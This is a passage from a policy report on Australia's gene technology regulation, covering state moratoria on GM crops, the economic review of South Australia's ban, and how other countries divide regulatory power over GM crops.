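A state that bans a crop on safety grounds is claiming that it may harm people or the environment, while a marketing ban requires only that some buyers will refuse the state's produce or pay less for it, whether or not their fears are justified. If each state could make its own finding on safety, the Regulator's assessment would be little more than advice.

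The legal barrier to a safety ban is weaker than this division suggests. The effect of section 16 does not depend on why a state passed a law. Ministers could not recognise a safety ban under paragraph (aa), and the ban would go against the governments' commitment to consistency, but that commitment is unenforceable. The states' own Acts are a firmer limit. Tasmania's, for example, allows the government to declare a GMO-free area to preserve the identity of non-GM crops and animals for marketing purposes. A farmer could therefore ask a court to overturn a minister's declaration made for some other reason. But a court will not examine a parliament's motives for extending a ban by amending the Act.

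Tasmania's ban is the hardest to classify. Companies tested GM canola there between 1998 and 2000. In *Genetically Modified Organisms Control Amendment Bill 2019 (No 33)*, the state parliamentarian Armitage (2019) read parliament a radio report that the ban followed the escape of modified canola from secret trial sites. Young reported that the state declared itself GM-free under its Plant Quarantine Act, a law designed to keep out pests and diseases. The Genetically Modified Organisms Control Act 2004 later gave the ban a marketing purpose.

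The state also kept strict controls on the old trial sites. *Red tape for Tasmanian canola growers slashed* (Best, 2026) reports that landholders at 77 sites worked under permits or exemptions with strict conditions for a quarter of a century. The Tasmanian Government (2026) announced only in July that it would ease these conditions, having accepted that canola seed does not survive in the soil indefinitely. The conditions resemble quarantine, but they also make sense as marketing, because one surviving plant would undermine the claim that the island is GMO-free.

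Tasmania's handling of gene editing fits a marketing purpose better. When the national scheme stopped treating SDN-1 organisms as GMOs in October 2019, Tasmania decided to keep regulating them. The Tasmanian Government's *Boosting Tasmania's GMO-free brand* (2019) explained that the state wanted a clear and consistent message in the marketplace. In April 2026 the state reversed this decision but kept its ban on GMOs, according to ISAAA's *Tasmania Revises Gene Technology Policy* (2026). Grain Trade Australia approved in *GTA welcomes Tasmania's alignment on gene technology*, partly because the change brought the state into line with its main trading partners.

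Tasmania's ban therefore probably began with fear of contamination and became a marketing policy later. These motives are hard to separate, because buyers' worries about safety affect prices, and a government can restate almost any safety concern as a concern about buyers. When the state extended its ban in 2019, its parliament heard that GMO-free status was part of a reputation for products that were "safe, clean and reliable" (Parliament of Tasmania, 2019). Tasmania's ban also covers animals, but paragraph (aa) mentions only crops, so the ministers could not have recognised the ban on animals in a crop-zone principle.

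The distinction still matters because it determines what evidence reviews consider. Tasmania's 2018–19 review examined marketing effects, and a South Australian review at the same time excluded health and the environment. Four of the 19 individually written submissions in favour of keeping South Australia's ban raised unknown risks to health or the environment, but the reviewer left these risks to federal agencies. People who opposed GM crops on safety grounds therefore gained a ban that suited them but could not use their main argument to defend it.

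### Each state's ban

| State or territory | Law | What it banned | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Gene Technology (GM Crop Moratorium) Act 2003 | Commercial GM crops, with exceptions such as cotton | 2003 | Canola allowed from 2008; Act expired on 1 July 2021 |
| Victoria | Control of Genetically Modified Crops Act 2004 | Commercial GM canola | 2004 | Ban expired in 2008 after a review found the market concerns largely overcome |
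| Western Australia | Genetically Modified Crops Free Areas Act 2003 | All GM crops without an exemption | 2003–04 | Cotton exempt from 2008 and canola from 2010; Act repealed in October 2016 with growers' support |
| South Australia | Genetically Modified Crops Management Act 2004 | Growing and transporting GM food crops | 2003–04 | Ban lifted on the mainland in 2020 after an economic review; kept on Kangaroo Island |
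| Tasmania | Plant Quarantine Act, then the Genetically Modified Organisms Control Act 2004 | Release of GMOs without a permit | 2001 | In force until 16 November 2029, to protect the state's brand |
| Australian Capital Territory | Gene Technology (GM Crop Moratorium) Act 2004 | Growing GM crops, with exemptions for trials | 2004 | Still in force |
| Queensland, Northern Territory | None | Nothing | – | Never had a ban |

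New South Wales and Victoria reviewed their bans in 2007. *State Regulation of GM Crops*, by CropLife Australia, the industry body for pesticide and seed companies, reports that both reviews found earlier concerns about markets and about keeping GM and non-GM crops separate had largely been overcome. Western Australia lifted its ban in stages, and its government still describes the repealed law as based on marketing and unrelated to safety.

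Among the mainland states, South Australia took longest to reverse its position. In 2008 its government rejected an advisory committee's recommendation to lift the ban everywhere except Kangaroo Island. In November 2017 a Greens bill to extend the ban until 2025 passed the upper house by one vote, according to the campaign site GMWatch's *South Australia is GM-free-secure till 2025* (2017). The Liberal Party won the state election four months later, and in 2020 the government and the Labor opposition agreed to end the ban on the state's mainland.

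The new law let mainland councils apply to stay GM-free. Eleven did, including the council for the Barossa, a wine region. The state's advisory committee found that none had shown enough evidence of a marketing benefit, and in November 2020 the minister refused all the applications. An earlier bill would have ended Kangaroo Island's ban in September 2025, but parliament kept the ban in place, and Barossa Council's *Genetically Modified (GM) Crop moratorium* describes it as indefinite.

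The remaining bans cover Tasmania, Kangaroo Island and the small, mostly urban Australian Capital Territory. The territory's government evidently still treats its Act as active, since it appointed a new advisory council under it in September 2025, with terms running to July 2028.

### Did the bans pay?

A marketing ban assumes that buyers favour a region's produce because nobody there grows GM crops, a claim economists can test. South Australia's Liberal government had promised a review before the election, and it chose Kym Anderson, an emeritus professor of economics at the University of Adelaide, to conduct it. In *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, Anderson (2019) looked for signs of better prices or market access, then estimated what canola farmers had lost.

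Non-GM canola sells for more than GM canola. At Kwinana, a Western Australian port that handles both kinds, the premium averaged $32 a tonne, or about 6 per cent, between the 2011–12 and 2017–18 seasons. Campaigners cited such premiums as a reason to keep South Australia's ban. But Western Australian farmers who grow non-GM canola get this premium even if their neighbours grow GM canola. To justify a ban, South Australian farmers would have to earn an additional premium because their whole state was GM-free.

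Anderson relied on a study that compared the prices farmers received at the main ports of South Australia, Victoria and Western Australia from 2012 to 2017. Wheat, barley and canola sold for no more in South Australia, and if anything for slightly less. The state had no clear advantage in the European Union either, even though the EU has some of the strictest rules on GM imports. Over the same years, the EU took an average of 72 per cent of South Australia's canola exports, 71 per cent of Western Australia's and 69 per cent of New South Wales's.

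Port prices are good evidence about bulk grain, although they also depend on freight costs and competition among buyers. They would not show a benefit to wine, fruit or packaged food. A wine industry body and producers in the Adelaide Hills told Anderson that the ban helped their image, but they did not estimate what that was worth.

Whether a ban is needed for market access depends partly on how pure a crop the buyer wants. The company that handles 90 per cent of Western Australia's grain found GM canola above the permitted level in 0.04 per cent of loads over five harvests, and the EU tolerates up to 0.9 per cent GM content. Keeping GM and non-GM crops this separate satisfies most buyers without a ban. Kangaroo Island's growers, however, sell to Japanese customers who want grain with no GM content. Anderson accepted that the island could keep that market if it stayed GM-free, and calculated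 that exempting it would reduce the benefit of lifting South Australia's ban by less than 2 per cent.

Organic farmers can face a similarly strict test. After Western Australia allowed GM canola, the organic farmer Steve Marsh lost certification when GM canola from his neighbour Michael Baxter's farm turned up on his land. Marsh sued Baxter and lost. Anderson argues, probably correctly, that such disputes are rare and that farmers usually settle them by talking, but this would not have helped Marsh.

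Anderson estimated the cost of the ban by comparing the gross margins (income per hectare minus the costs that vary with the crop) of glyphosate-tolerant GM canola and the most common non-GM type in South Australia. The GM crop would yield 1.50 tonnes a hectare instead of 1.35 but sell for $500 a tonne instead of $526, so it would bring in $750 a hectare instead of $710. Variable costs would be almost the same, because the GM grower spends less on seed and weed control but pays a technology fee and more for freight. The GM crop's gross margin would therefore be $38 a hectare higher.

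Anderson assumed that, starting in 2004, GM canola would have spread over five years to a tenth of the state's 225,000 hectares of canola and then stayed at that level. Adding up the GM area for each year to 2018 gives 292,500 hectares. At $38 a hectare, the ban cost farmers about $11 million over 15 years. Keeping it until 2025 would have cost another $5 million, or up to $53 million if a new canola rich in omega-3 oil had sold at a premium and spread to 30 per cent of the area.

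Politicians and journalists quoted a figure of $33 million, which comes from changing one number. Anderson lowered the non-GM yield to 1.20 tonnes, South Australia's average since the ban began, but left the GM yield at 1.50, which is based on the national average. This tripled the gain to $113 a hectare, but part of that gain comes from comparing South Australian yields with national ones, not from the variety. If GM canola had the same 10 per cent advantage over South Australia's average, the gain would be about $36 a hectare, and the total would again be about $11 million.

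Anderson presented $33 million as the upper end of the estimate. The state's primary industries department, PIRSA, reported it as "approximately $33 million" in *Reviews and consultation of GM crops*, and a news report that the Genetic Literacy Project republished in 2020 reported it as "at least" $33 million. Even $33 million is only $2.2 million a year, in a state that exported between $158 million and $301 million of canola a year from 2012 to 2017.

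Anderson also concluded that the ban had driven away agricultural research, which could matter more than canola income. Companies have little reason to develop a GM variety for a place where nobody may grow it. The evidence is mainly examples, such as Bayer opening a $14 million breeding centre in Victoria while funding shrank for a plant genomics centre in Adelaide. These examples fit the argument but do not separate the effect of the ban from other reasons for choosing Victoria.

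The sharpest critic was John Paull, who argued in *A Review of the Independent Review* (2019) that Anderson was not independent, having promoted GM crops for two decades. Paull also pointed out that 78 per cent of the 216 submissions wanted to keep the ban. Anderson had set aside 150 near-identical campaign letters, most of which arrived late and from other states, and found that 59 per cent of the remaining 66 submissions wanted the ban removed. Both counts are right, but they are not evidence of whether the ban raised prices. Anderson's known views are a good reason to check the $11 million estimate, but it follows from the inputs, which are public.

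Tasmania has even less evidence that its ban pays. Anderson reports that the state's own analysis in 2014 estimated that a five-year extension would have a net cost of $1.5 million, 70 per cent of it in regulatory costs to the government. The government extended the ban anyway, and in 2019 extended it for another ten years. According to Grain Central's *Tasmania extends ban on GMOs* (2019), the state's main farmers' association welcomed the 2019 decision and said that GMO-free status was an important part of the Tasmanian brand, though nobody appears to have measured what the brand gains from it.

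### What the opt-outs did to the scheme

Defenders can argue that the opt-outs kept doubtful states in the scheme. In May 2002 most states, including Tasmania, had not yet passed their own gene technology laws. All eventually did, and none has left the scheme. A government whose farmers feared for their exports could ban a crop without rejecting the Regulator or the national safety rules. The differences between states also produced evidence, since Anderson could test South Australia's ban only because Victoria and Western Australia had lifted theirs.

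However, no state has said on record that it would have stayed out of the scheme without the crop-zone provision. The states could also have banned genetically modified crops under their general lawmaking powers, as Tasmania had already done. The provision may have reassured hesitant governments, but the record does not show that the scheme depended on it.

Critics say the opt-outs defeated the purpose of a national system. CropLife Australia's *Review of the Gene Technology Act 2000* (2011) argued that the Regulator worked well for companies seeking approval but that state intervention was causing problems. David Tribe's *Ascendancy of agricultural biotechnology in the Australian political mainstream* (2014) gives much of the history behind this view. Farmers began growing GM cotton in 1996, before the scheme existed. The Regulator approved GM canola in 2003, but state bans delayed it until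 2008 in New South Wales and Victoria and 2010 in Western Australia.

Tribe, a University of Melbourne academic who favours the technology, does not attribute the bans to party politics. Federal Labor governments supported gene technology from 2007 to 2013 while Labor governments in South Australia and Tasmania kept their bans. Queensland, which grows cotton, never had a ban, even under Labor. Later, a Liberal government ended South Australia's mainland ban and another extended Tasmania's, which supports Tribe's view.

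The delay probably cost less than supporters of GM canola predicted. A 2007 forecast for the Commonwealth assumed that GM varieties would take over 80 per cent of the canola area within eight years. By 2017 they covered at most about 20 per cent in the three states that allowed them. According to Anderson, one reason was that breeders developed good non-GM hybrids, partly because of the bans. Nobody can count the crops that companies never developed for Australia because they expected states to block them.

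One state's ban could also burden other states. South Australia, which lies between Western Australia and the eastern states, banned transporting GM crops as well as growing them. Traders therefore could not send GM canola grain or seed overland between west and east, although farmers on both sides could legally grow it. The transport ban went well beyond preserving the identity of South Australia's own crops.

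The record supports the critics on market access but not on safety. A licensed crop could be legal in one state and illegal in the next for up to 17 years, but no state set up a safety assessment to rival the Regulator's. In their response to the 2011 review (National Gene Technology Scheme, 2022), the governments agreed that the Act was working well but that the states and territories' implementation of it needed attention.

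Canola is a fairly minor crop in South Australia, where wheat is worth far more. If the Regulator ever licenses a GM wheat for commercial growing, the states will face the same question about buyers with much more money at stake. When New South Wales dropped its ban, Phelps complained that the state had given up its power to refuse a particular crop on marketing grounds, according to GMWatch. New South Wales and Western Australia would now need new Acts to keep such a wheat out. In Victoria, the agriculture minister still had legal control over the planting of GM crops when Anderson reported in 2019.

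## How other countries divided the task

Australia's states can keep out a licensed crop, but they cannot redo the safety assessment behind the licence. Other countries divide power between national and regional governments differently. They vary in which government makes the law, which one decides on applications, and whether a region may refuse an organism that the national authorities have approved.

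### Belgium's cooperation agreement

Belgium resembles Australia most closely, because it too needed a formal agreement between governments that each held part of the power. In the early 1990s it was transferring environmental protection to its three regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels), while agriculture and public health stayed federal. It also had to use its own law to achieve the results set by two European directives of 1990, one on contained work with modified micro-organisms and one on releases into the environment. Both directives involved regional and federal powers.

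At first, Flanders decided to write both directives into its own environmental code, while Belgium's regions held talks with one another on the first directive and with the federal government on the second. By 1993 the negotiators wanted one agreement to cover everything, according to *Historical steps in the development of the Cooperation Agreement on Biosafety* on biosafety.be, Belgium's official biosafety website. They adopted the final text on 25 April 1997 under a 1980 law that lets the federal state and the regions create common institutions and exercise powers jointly. The website's *Cooperation Agreement on Biosafety* lists the four laws that approved it, from Wallonia's in June 1997 to that of Brussels in May 1998. Australia's governments also promised one another matching laws, but their Agreement has no legal force of its own, whereas four parliaments approved Belgium's.

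Belgium's three regions regulate contained work through the environmental permits that laboratories need anyway. Each region has its own decree, much as each Australian mirror state has its own Act. According to biosafety.be's *Implementation of the contained use legislation in Belgium*, the regions harmonised their decrees before the agreement was final and revised them through a joint group when the European directive changed in 1998. They had a strong reason to keep their decrees current, since the European Commission can take a member state to court for failing to carry out a directive, a power that no Australian government has over another.

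In Belgium, federal ministers authorise releases of GMOs under federal law, but a field trial also needs the agreement of the minister of the region where it will take place. Putting a product on the market is a purely federal matter, according to biosafety.be's *Deliberate release of GMOs in Belgium*. A Belgian region can therefore veto a trial, which an Australian state cannot do through the licensing process, but the region has no similar veto over commercial approval.

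All four governments take scientific advice from the same two bodies, the Biosafety Advisory Council and a permanent expert service at Sciensano, the federal health institute. They can disagree about what to allow, but they start from the same assessment. This shared advisory system is Belgium's nearest equivalent to Australia's Regulator, although ministers make the decisions.

In 2008 federal ministers, rather than the region with the veto, refused to let the Flemish research institute VIB plant a trial of modified poplars near Ghent, although the Advisory Council had given favourable advice. The Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, suspended the refusal, and VIB planted the trial in 2009.

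The arrangement slowed Belgium's legislation. The country took seven years to write its decree on releases, and the European Court of Justice ruled against it for missing the deadline. The court did so again in September 2004 over a replacement directive. The division of powers explains much of the first delay but less of the second. In 2002 the federal cabinet rejected a draft because the coalition parties disagreed about disclosing the location of trials and about the greens' proposal for an ethical and socio-economic opinion on every project. A new coalition without the greens passed the decree in February 2005 and dropped those opinions.

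### National law in Germany, Canada and the United States

Germany has one national statute, the Genetic Engineering Act of 1990, but the sixteen states, or Länder, carry out much of it. A Land authority approves and inspects laboratories, and consults a national expert committee about the riskier work. A federal office decides on field trials after asking the Land for a non-binding opinion. Commercial approval goes through European Union procedures. The Länder also monitor what happens in the field. This division is normal in Germany because the constitution has the Länder administer most federal law. Australia would have had something similar if the Commonwealth had written the rules and left state agencies to certify laboratories.

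Saxony-Anhalt, which wanted to attract biotechnology companies, challenged amendments to the statute in the Federal Constitutional Court. The amendments created a public register of GM fields and made growers liable when their crops spread into a neighbour's harvest. In November 2010 the court upheld them and ruled that the federal power over genetic engineering covers plants and animals as well as people. A single Land therefore cannot loosen the rules. There was a separate dispute over whether a Land should be able to tighten them, and in 2017 the governing parties failed to agree on a bill that would have settled how Germany and its Länder could ban GM crops under the European rules.

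Canada regulates plants according to their traits, whatever method produced them. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency must approve the release of any plant with a trait that is new to the Canadian environment and could make the plant harmful, and Health Canada assesses novel foods. A canola that tolerates a weedkiller because of a chemically induced mutation went through this process in the 1990s, although the same plant would not need a licence from Australia's Regulator. Federal agencies make these decisions, and the provinces have no formal vote.

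No court appears to have ruled on a provincial ban on GM crops. Several municipalities in British Columbia have declared their opposition to these crops, but mostly through resolutions with little legal force. The closest case is *Spraytech v Hudson* (2001), in which the Supreme Court of Canada let a Quebec town restrict the cosmetic use of federally registered pesticides, because a company could obey both laws by not spraying. A province might defend a ban on growing an approved crop in the same way, since federal approval allows farmers to plant it but does not require them to. State bans in Australia work similarly, although nothing in Canadian gene technology law provides for a provincial ban.

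Canada's federal assessment of genetically modified crops did not cover markets, so farmers who feared for their exports had to apply commercial pressure. When Monsanto wanted to sell a glyphosate-tolerant wheat, the Canadian Wheat Board, which marketed the prairie crop, warned that foreign buyers would refuse it. Monsanto shelved the wheat in May 2004, before the question of who could lawfully block it arose.

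The United States never passed a general gene technology law. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture covers modified plants that might act as plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency covers pesticides that a plant produces, and the Food and Drug Administration covers food. A developer may have to deal with all three. Courts can also change the rules. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the agriculture department's 2020 rules, which had exempted many gene-edited plants, and restored the older ones.

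The main test of local refusal came from Hawaii, where seed companies breed crops all year. In 2013 Hawaii County restricted the outdoor growing of GM crops, and in November 2014 voters in Maui County banned it until the county had studied the effects on health and the environment. A federal appeal court struck down both measures on 18 November 2016. It also ruled against a Kauai ordinance on pesticide use and disclosure that did not ban the crops.

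In the Maui case, *Atay v County of Maui*, the court held that the federal Plant Protection Act overrode the voters' ban only for plants that the agriculture department still regulated as possible pests, which mostly meant plants in field trials. For crops the department had released from regulation, the ban failed because Hawaii's own farming laws left no room for a county to add to them. A state legislature could presumably still ban those crops.

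Events in Oregon fit this reading, as the fate of two county bans on GM crops depended on what the state had allowed. In 2013 the legislature barred local rules on seeds but exempted Jackson County, which already had a GM ban on the ballot. Its voters passed the ban in 2014, and a federal judge upheld it the following year. Voters in neighbouring Josephine County, which had no exemption, passed a similar ban, and a state court struck it down.

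Congress can still close this gap when it wants to. Vermont began requiring labels on GM food on 1 July 2016, and by the end of the month Congress had replaced the state's rule with a national one.

### State consent in India

India's central government regulates GMOs under 1989 rules made under the Environment (Protection) Act. The environment ministry's Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee assesses applications. But the constitution makes agriculture a state responsibility, and since 2011 the committee has expected developers to get a state's written consent before holding a field trial there.

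A cotton trial showed how much this consent matters. The company Bioseed wanted to test cotton modified to resist the pink bollworm, a pest that had overcome earlier varieties, in four states. By 2023 Haryana had agreed, but Telangana, Maharashtra and Gujarat had not, and Gujarat reportedly gave no reason. An Australian state that opposed a trial could send its advice to the Regulator or go to court, but it could not stop the licence by staying silent. The Indian rule is also harsher on developers than a ban on commercial growing, because it can prevent them from collecting the local data needed for a later assessment.

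States had influence even before the rule. In February 2010, after state governments objected, the environment minister stopped the release of an insect-resistant aubergine that the committee had cleared.

The longest-running dispute concerns a modified mustard called DMH-11, which researchers at the University of Delhi developed to make higher-yielding hybrids easier to breed. They applied for release in 2015, and the ministry approved it in October 2022. Campaigners rather than states challenged the approval in the Supreme Court. In July 2024 the two judges hearing the case disagreed on whether the approval was lawful, and the case went to a larger bench. Both judges told the central government to write a national policy on GM crops in consultation with the states. State consent had not made the central approval more secure against a challenge.

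### A national ban in Switzerland

Switzerland bans the commercial growing of GM crops nationwide, so its cantons do not need a right to refuse them. A federal Gene Technology Act took effect in 2004. In November 2005, 55.7 per cent of voters and a majority in every canton backed a five-year ban. Parliament has extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2030.

The ban does not cover research, and the federal environment office can authorise field trials. The national research institute Agroscope has grown modified plants at a guarded site in Zurich since 2014. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from the GM plants it studied, but parliament kept the ban. As in Tasmania, the ban no longer rests on safety arguments, but Switzerland avoided the border problems that South Australia's transport ban caused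 for its neighbours. The drawback is that no canton can opt in, so farmers in a canton that wanted GM crops would have to wait for the whole country to allow them.

### The European Union's right to refuse

The member states of the European Union, which is not a federation, faced the same problem as Australia's states. The Union authorises a GM crop after an assessment led by the European Food Safety Authority, and a member state normally cannot keep an authorised crop out. Before 2015 a member state could ban a crop by citing new evidence of harm. According to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*, several did so, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, let the bans stand although the food authority found the evidence insufficient. Governments with political or economic objections had to present them as scientific ones.

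The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave member states another way to refuse a genetically modified crop. While the Union is considering the crop, a member state can ask the Commission, without giving a reason, to exclude all or part of its territory from the authorisation. The Commission passes the request to the company, and the exclusion takes effect unless the company insists on the original area within 30 days.

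If a company refuses a state's request to be left out of an authorisation, the state can still ban cultivation once the Union has authorised the crop. It must give reasons other than the risks that the food authority has assessed, such as land use, farm policy, socio-economic effects or the difficulty of keeping GM and other crops apart. The state must send a draft to the Commission at least 75 days before adopting the ban, and the company may not plant in the meantime. Neither the request nor the ban lets a state stop imports or sales. Australia's crop zones also separate safety from other objections, but their ground, "marketing purposes", is much narrower than the European ones.

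The directive also covered crops that already had authorisation, for which states had six months to apply. At the time these were mainly MON 810, a Monsanto maize that makes its own insecticide. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) lists 19 member states that asked to exclude it. Seventeen wanted their whole territory covered, though Germany made an exception for research. Belgium asked only for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not England. Monsanto objected to none of the requests, so these regions obtained their own bans through their national governments despite having no vote in Brussels.

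The practical effect was small at first. According to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015), none of the five countries then growing GM maize asked for an exclusion, so farmers there kept planting it.

Cases involving the Italian farmer Giorgio Fidenato tested both the old system and the new one. Italy banned the GM maize MON 810 by ministerial decree in 2013, and Fidenato planted it the next year and was prosecuted, EUbusiness reported. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that precaution alone did not allow a member state to use emergency powers against an authorised GM crop, and that a serious risk had to be evident. By then Italy had obtained an exclusion for the maize under the 2015 directive. Italian authorities fined a farmer for planting it in breach of that exclusion and ordered him to destroy the plants, and the case, which bears Fidenato's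 name, went back to the Court of Justice.

This time Italy won, and the judgment of 5 February 2026 upheld the whole procedure (Court of Justice of the EU, *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified*, 2026). The court found no breach of the free movement of goods, because people could still import and buy products containing the maize, and no unlawful discrimination between farmers in different countries. Much of its reasoning depended on treating Monsanto's silence as consent, which meant Italy did not have to justify the ban. Geraci's *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market* describes the change as a move from a "science-centric" model to geographical flexibility.

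### Gene-edited plants in the European Union

The Union has since narrowed the right to refuse. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the Union's GMO laws covered organisms made with newer gene-editing methods, so wheat with one disabled gene needed the same kind of authorisation as wheat with a bacterial gene. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June 2026, divides such plants into two categories.

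A category 1 plant is one that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The criteria allow deletions of any size and substitutions and insertions of limited size, and cap the number of changes according to how many copies of its genome the plant carries. They also allow larger insertions from plants that breeders could have crossed with it. The developer must not have intended the plant to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide. A plant that meets these tests is entirely exempt from GMO law. Any other plant made with these techniques falls into category 2 and still needs a risk assessment and authorisation.

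In Australia, a wheat with one gene disabled is not a GMO, but a wheat with a single DNA letter copied from a wild relative is. In Europe both plants could qualify for category 1, because the test applies to the finished plant and disregards foreign DNA that the breeder used and then removed. But a European breeder must obtain an official decision before releasing the plant, while an Australian breeder can decide alone that the first wheat falls outside the law. In Europe, seed of category 1 plants must be labelled, and organic farmers may not use it.

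Member states can still refuse cultivation of category 2 plants but not category 1 plants, because the law no longer treats category 1 plants as GMOs. In 2015 the Union accepted that member states could decide whether to allow GM crops to be grown, but in 2026 it removed that choice for the plants breeders most want to develop. A government that wanted to regulate simple gene edits more strictly than the common rules, as Tasmania did from 2019 to 2026, could not use the opt-out to do so.

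The regulation took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the older GMO laws. The Commission still has to write the detailed requirements, including what a developer must submit to prove that a plant belongs in category 1.

### New Zealand without the federal machinery

New Zealand has no states, so its parliament can regulate every laboratory and farm directly. Its present law, the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996, is among the most restrictive in the developed world. The Gene Technology Bill, introduced in late 2024, would replace those controls with a system closely modelled on Australia's. The business ministry's *Gene technology regulation* describes a single regulator who would decide on applications, supported by an office inside the Environmental Protection Authority,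 a technical committee and a Māori committee. The Māori committee would advise on whether an application would harm Māori guardianship relationships with particular species.

New Zealand's bill omits the parts of the Australian scheme that exist because of Australia's constitution, such as corresponding laws, wind-back notices and the vote of nine ministers. It keeps the risk tiers, the assessment plans and the single decision-maker. This suggests that the licensing model can be separated from the agreement between governments, although New Zealand has yet to run the system.

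Local governments can restrict gene technology even in a unitary state such as New Zealand. Councils in Northland used their planning powers to control GM crops, and in 2015 the Environment Court held that they could do so even though a national agency already approved new organisms. The High Court agreed the following year. In *Gene tech law rewrite has a gaping ethics gap*, Baal reports that critics of the country's gene technology bill object to councils losing the right to exclude GMOs. Baal's own objection is that the bill copies Australia's regulator but omits any equivalent of its ethics and community committee.

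The bill has moved slowly even without federal bargaining. The government had expected the new system to be fully running by 2025. A parliamentary committee recommended changes in October 2025, and the New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2026), in the version published on 16 April, had reached only its second reading. Baal wrote on 22 July that the debate was due that week. A general election was set for 7 November, and in New Zealand a bill unfinished when a parliament ends lapses unless the next parliament votes to revive it. The bill's present status is therefore uncertain, and it would be unsafe to treat it as law.

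### Uniformity, speed and local refusal

The table leaves out contained laboratory work, which Belgium and Germany largely leave to their regions.

| System | Who makes the law | Who decides on releases | Can a region refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Commonwealth and states, by agreement | The Regulator | Yes, by banning cultivation |
| Belgium | Federal and regional governments, within EU law | Federal ministers | Yes for trials; for crops, through the EU opt-out |
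| Germany | Federal parliament, within EU law | Federal office for trials, EU for crops | Not on its own; the federal government opted out for the whole country |
| Canada | Federal parliament | Federal agencies | Untested |
| United States | Congress, through older statutes | Three federal agencies | States perhaps, for commercial crops; counties only if their state allows it |
| India | Central government | Environment ministry | Yes, by withholding consent to trials |
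| Switzerland | Federal parliament and voters | Federal environment office for trials | No need, as the ban is national |
| European Union | Parliament and Council | Commission and member states | Member states can, for cultivation but not sale |
| New Zealand (bill) | Parliament | A single regulator | Councils would lose the power |

Governments mostly centralised the safety assessment of crops but differed on who should control cultivation. Even Belgium, with four governments involved, has one scientific advisory system. Maui's voters came closest to requiring a rival assessment, but federal courts struck down their measure. Australia is typical in centralising assessment and more unusual in letting an independent official make the decision. In Belgium, India and the European Union, ministers or the Commission have the final say. Who makes the decision probably matters more to an applicant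 than whether a region can opt out.

Speed is much harder to compare because the published cases do not measure the same thing. Australia licensed Pioneer's canola about eight months after the application became public. Monsanto applied to renew its European authorisation for MON 810 in April 2007, and the Commission still had not decided when it issued the exclusions nine years later. India took seven years to approve its mustard, and then the courts became involved. These are single crops, chosen partly because they became controversial, so they do not represent average approval times. They do show that regional vetoes were not the main cause of the worst delays. Disputes within the central institutions held up the maize, the mustard and Belgium's second decree, though India's cotton is a clear exception.

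The case for allowing refusal is that a government that can refuse a crop for economic reasons has less need to dispute the safety assessment. The European experience before 2015 is good evidence that governments without that option will dispute it. The directive's drafters also hoped that refusal would make authorisation easier, since states would have less reason to block a crop that they could keep off their own land. That does not seem to have happened. A decade later, MON 810 was still the only GM crop that farmers in the Union could legally grow.

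The legal limits of refusal are also not fully settled, despite the number of bans. No Canadian court has ruled on a provincial ban, and the American judgments concern counties rather than states. India's states seldom have to give reasons for refusing, so it is impossible to tell how many refusals concern safety, markets or politics. In Europe, Monsanto never objected to an exclusion, and the Court of Justice relied on that fact in 2026. A company with a valuable new crop might well object, and the member state would then have to defend its reasons.

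## How well the scheme has lasted

The Gene Technology Agreement turned 25 in September 2026. How well it has lasted also depends on whether the governments' laws have stayed consistent and still suit the technology. Australia's scheme has survived without much trouble and kept its safety decisions uniform, but it has fallen behind the science.

### Nine governments, still

All nine governments had a minister in the Ministers' Meeting in mid-2026, according to the National Gene Technology Scheme's published list. There is no public sign that any of them has ever given notice of withdrawal or threatened to do so. The Regulator's office marked its 25th anniversary in June (OGTR, 2026).

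The scheme's survival is less impressive than it sounds, because the governments have had little reason to leave. A state could ban GM crops or neglect its gene technology Act without penalty, and the Commonwealth paid nearly all the Regulator's costs. Membership has become slightly more expensive since the 2019–20 budget, when the Commonwealth offered to pay only half the cost of the current reform and left the rest to the states and territories, according to the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Subscribe to updates*. A stricter agreement might have kept the laws more consistent but led one or two governments to leave.

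The scheme's record on uniformity is mixed. The Regulator has always made a single safety assessment for the whole country, but state laws drifted from Commonwealth law, and state bans made some licensed crops illegal for years. Successive reviewers asked the states to do better, but their requests grew milder. In 2006 Timbs and colleagues concluded that the crop bans were doing more harm than good and asked every government to recommit to a national approach, including on markets. By 2018 reviewers asked only that states keep their Acts in line and give their bans "ongoing consideration". Practice improved anyway, as Queensland and South Australia found quicker ways to copy Commonwealth changes and most of the bans ended.

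### The five-year reviews

The Agreement calls for a review of the scheme at least every five years, and the governments kept to this at first. The Act itself required the first review by June 2006. Timbs and colleagues, the independent panel that carried it out, received nearly 300 submissions and told ministers that no major changes were needed. No one had told the panel of any development that cast doubt on the Act's ability to cope with new technology. A second review followed in 2011. Ministers announced the third in July 2017, about a year late, and endorsed its final report in October 2018, according to the Legislative and Governance Forum on Gene Technology (2018), as the Ministers' Meeting was then called.

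A fourth review was therefore due by 2023. That April, the ministers postponed it for two years so that the reforms from the third review could take effect first (Gene Technology Ministers' Meeting, 2023). The reforms did not take effect, and *Priorities until December 2025* (Gene Technology Ministers' Meeting, 2025) gives no date for the fourth review. Officials were to advise on a date and on a separate review of the Agreement.

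The postponement made some sense, because a fourth review would have examined an Act that ministers had already agreed to rewrite. But it tied the review cycle to the rewriting of the Act, the slowest part of the governments' work. The Regulator also runs technical reviews of the regulations, but OGTR's *Technical Review of the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2019) explains that these must stay within existing policy. The five-yearly reviews are the only regular occasion when all nine governments reconsider the policy itself, and they have not held one since 2018.

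### One reform, from 2017 to now

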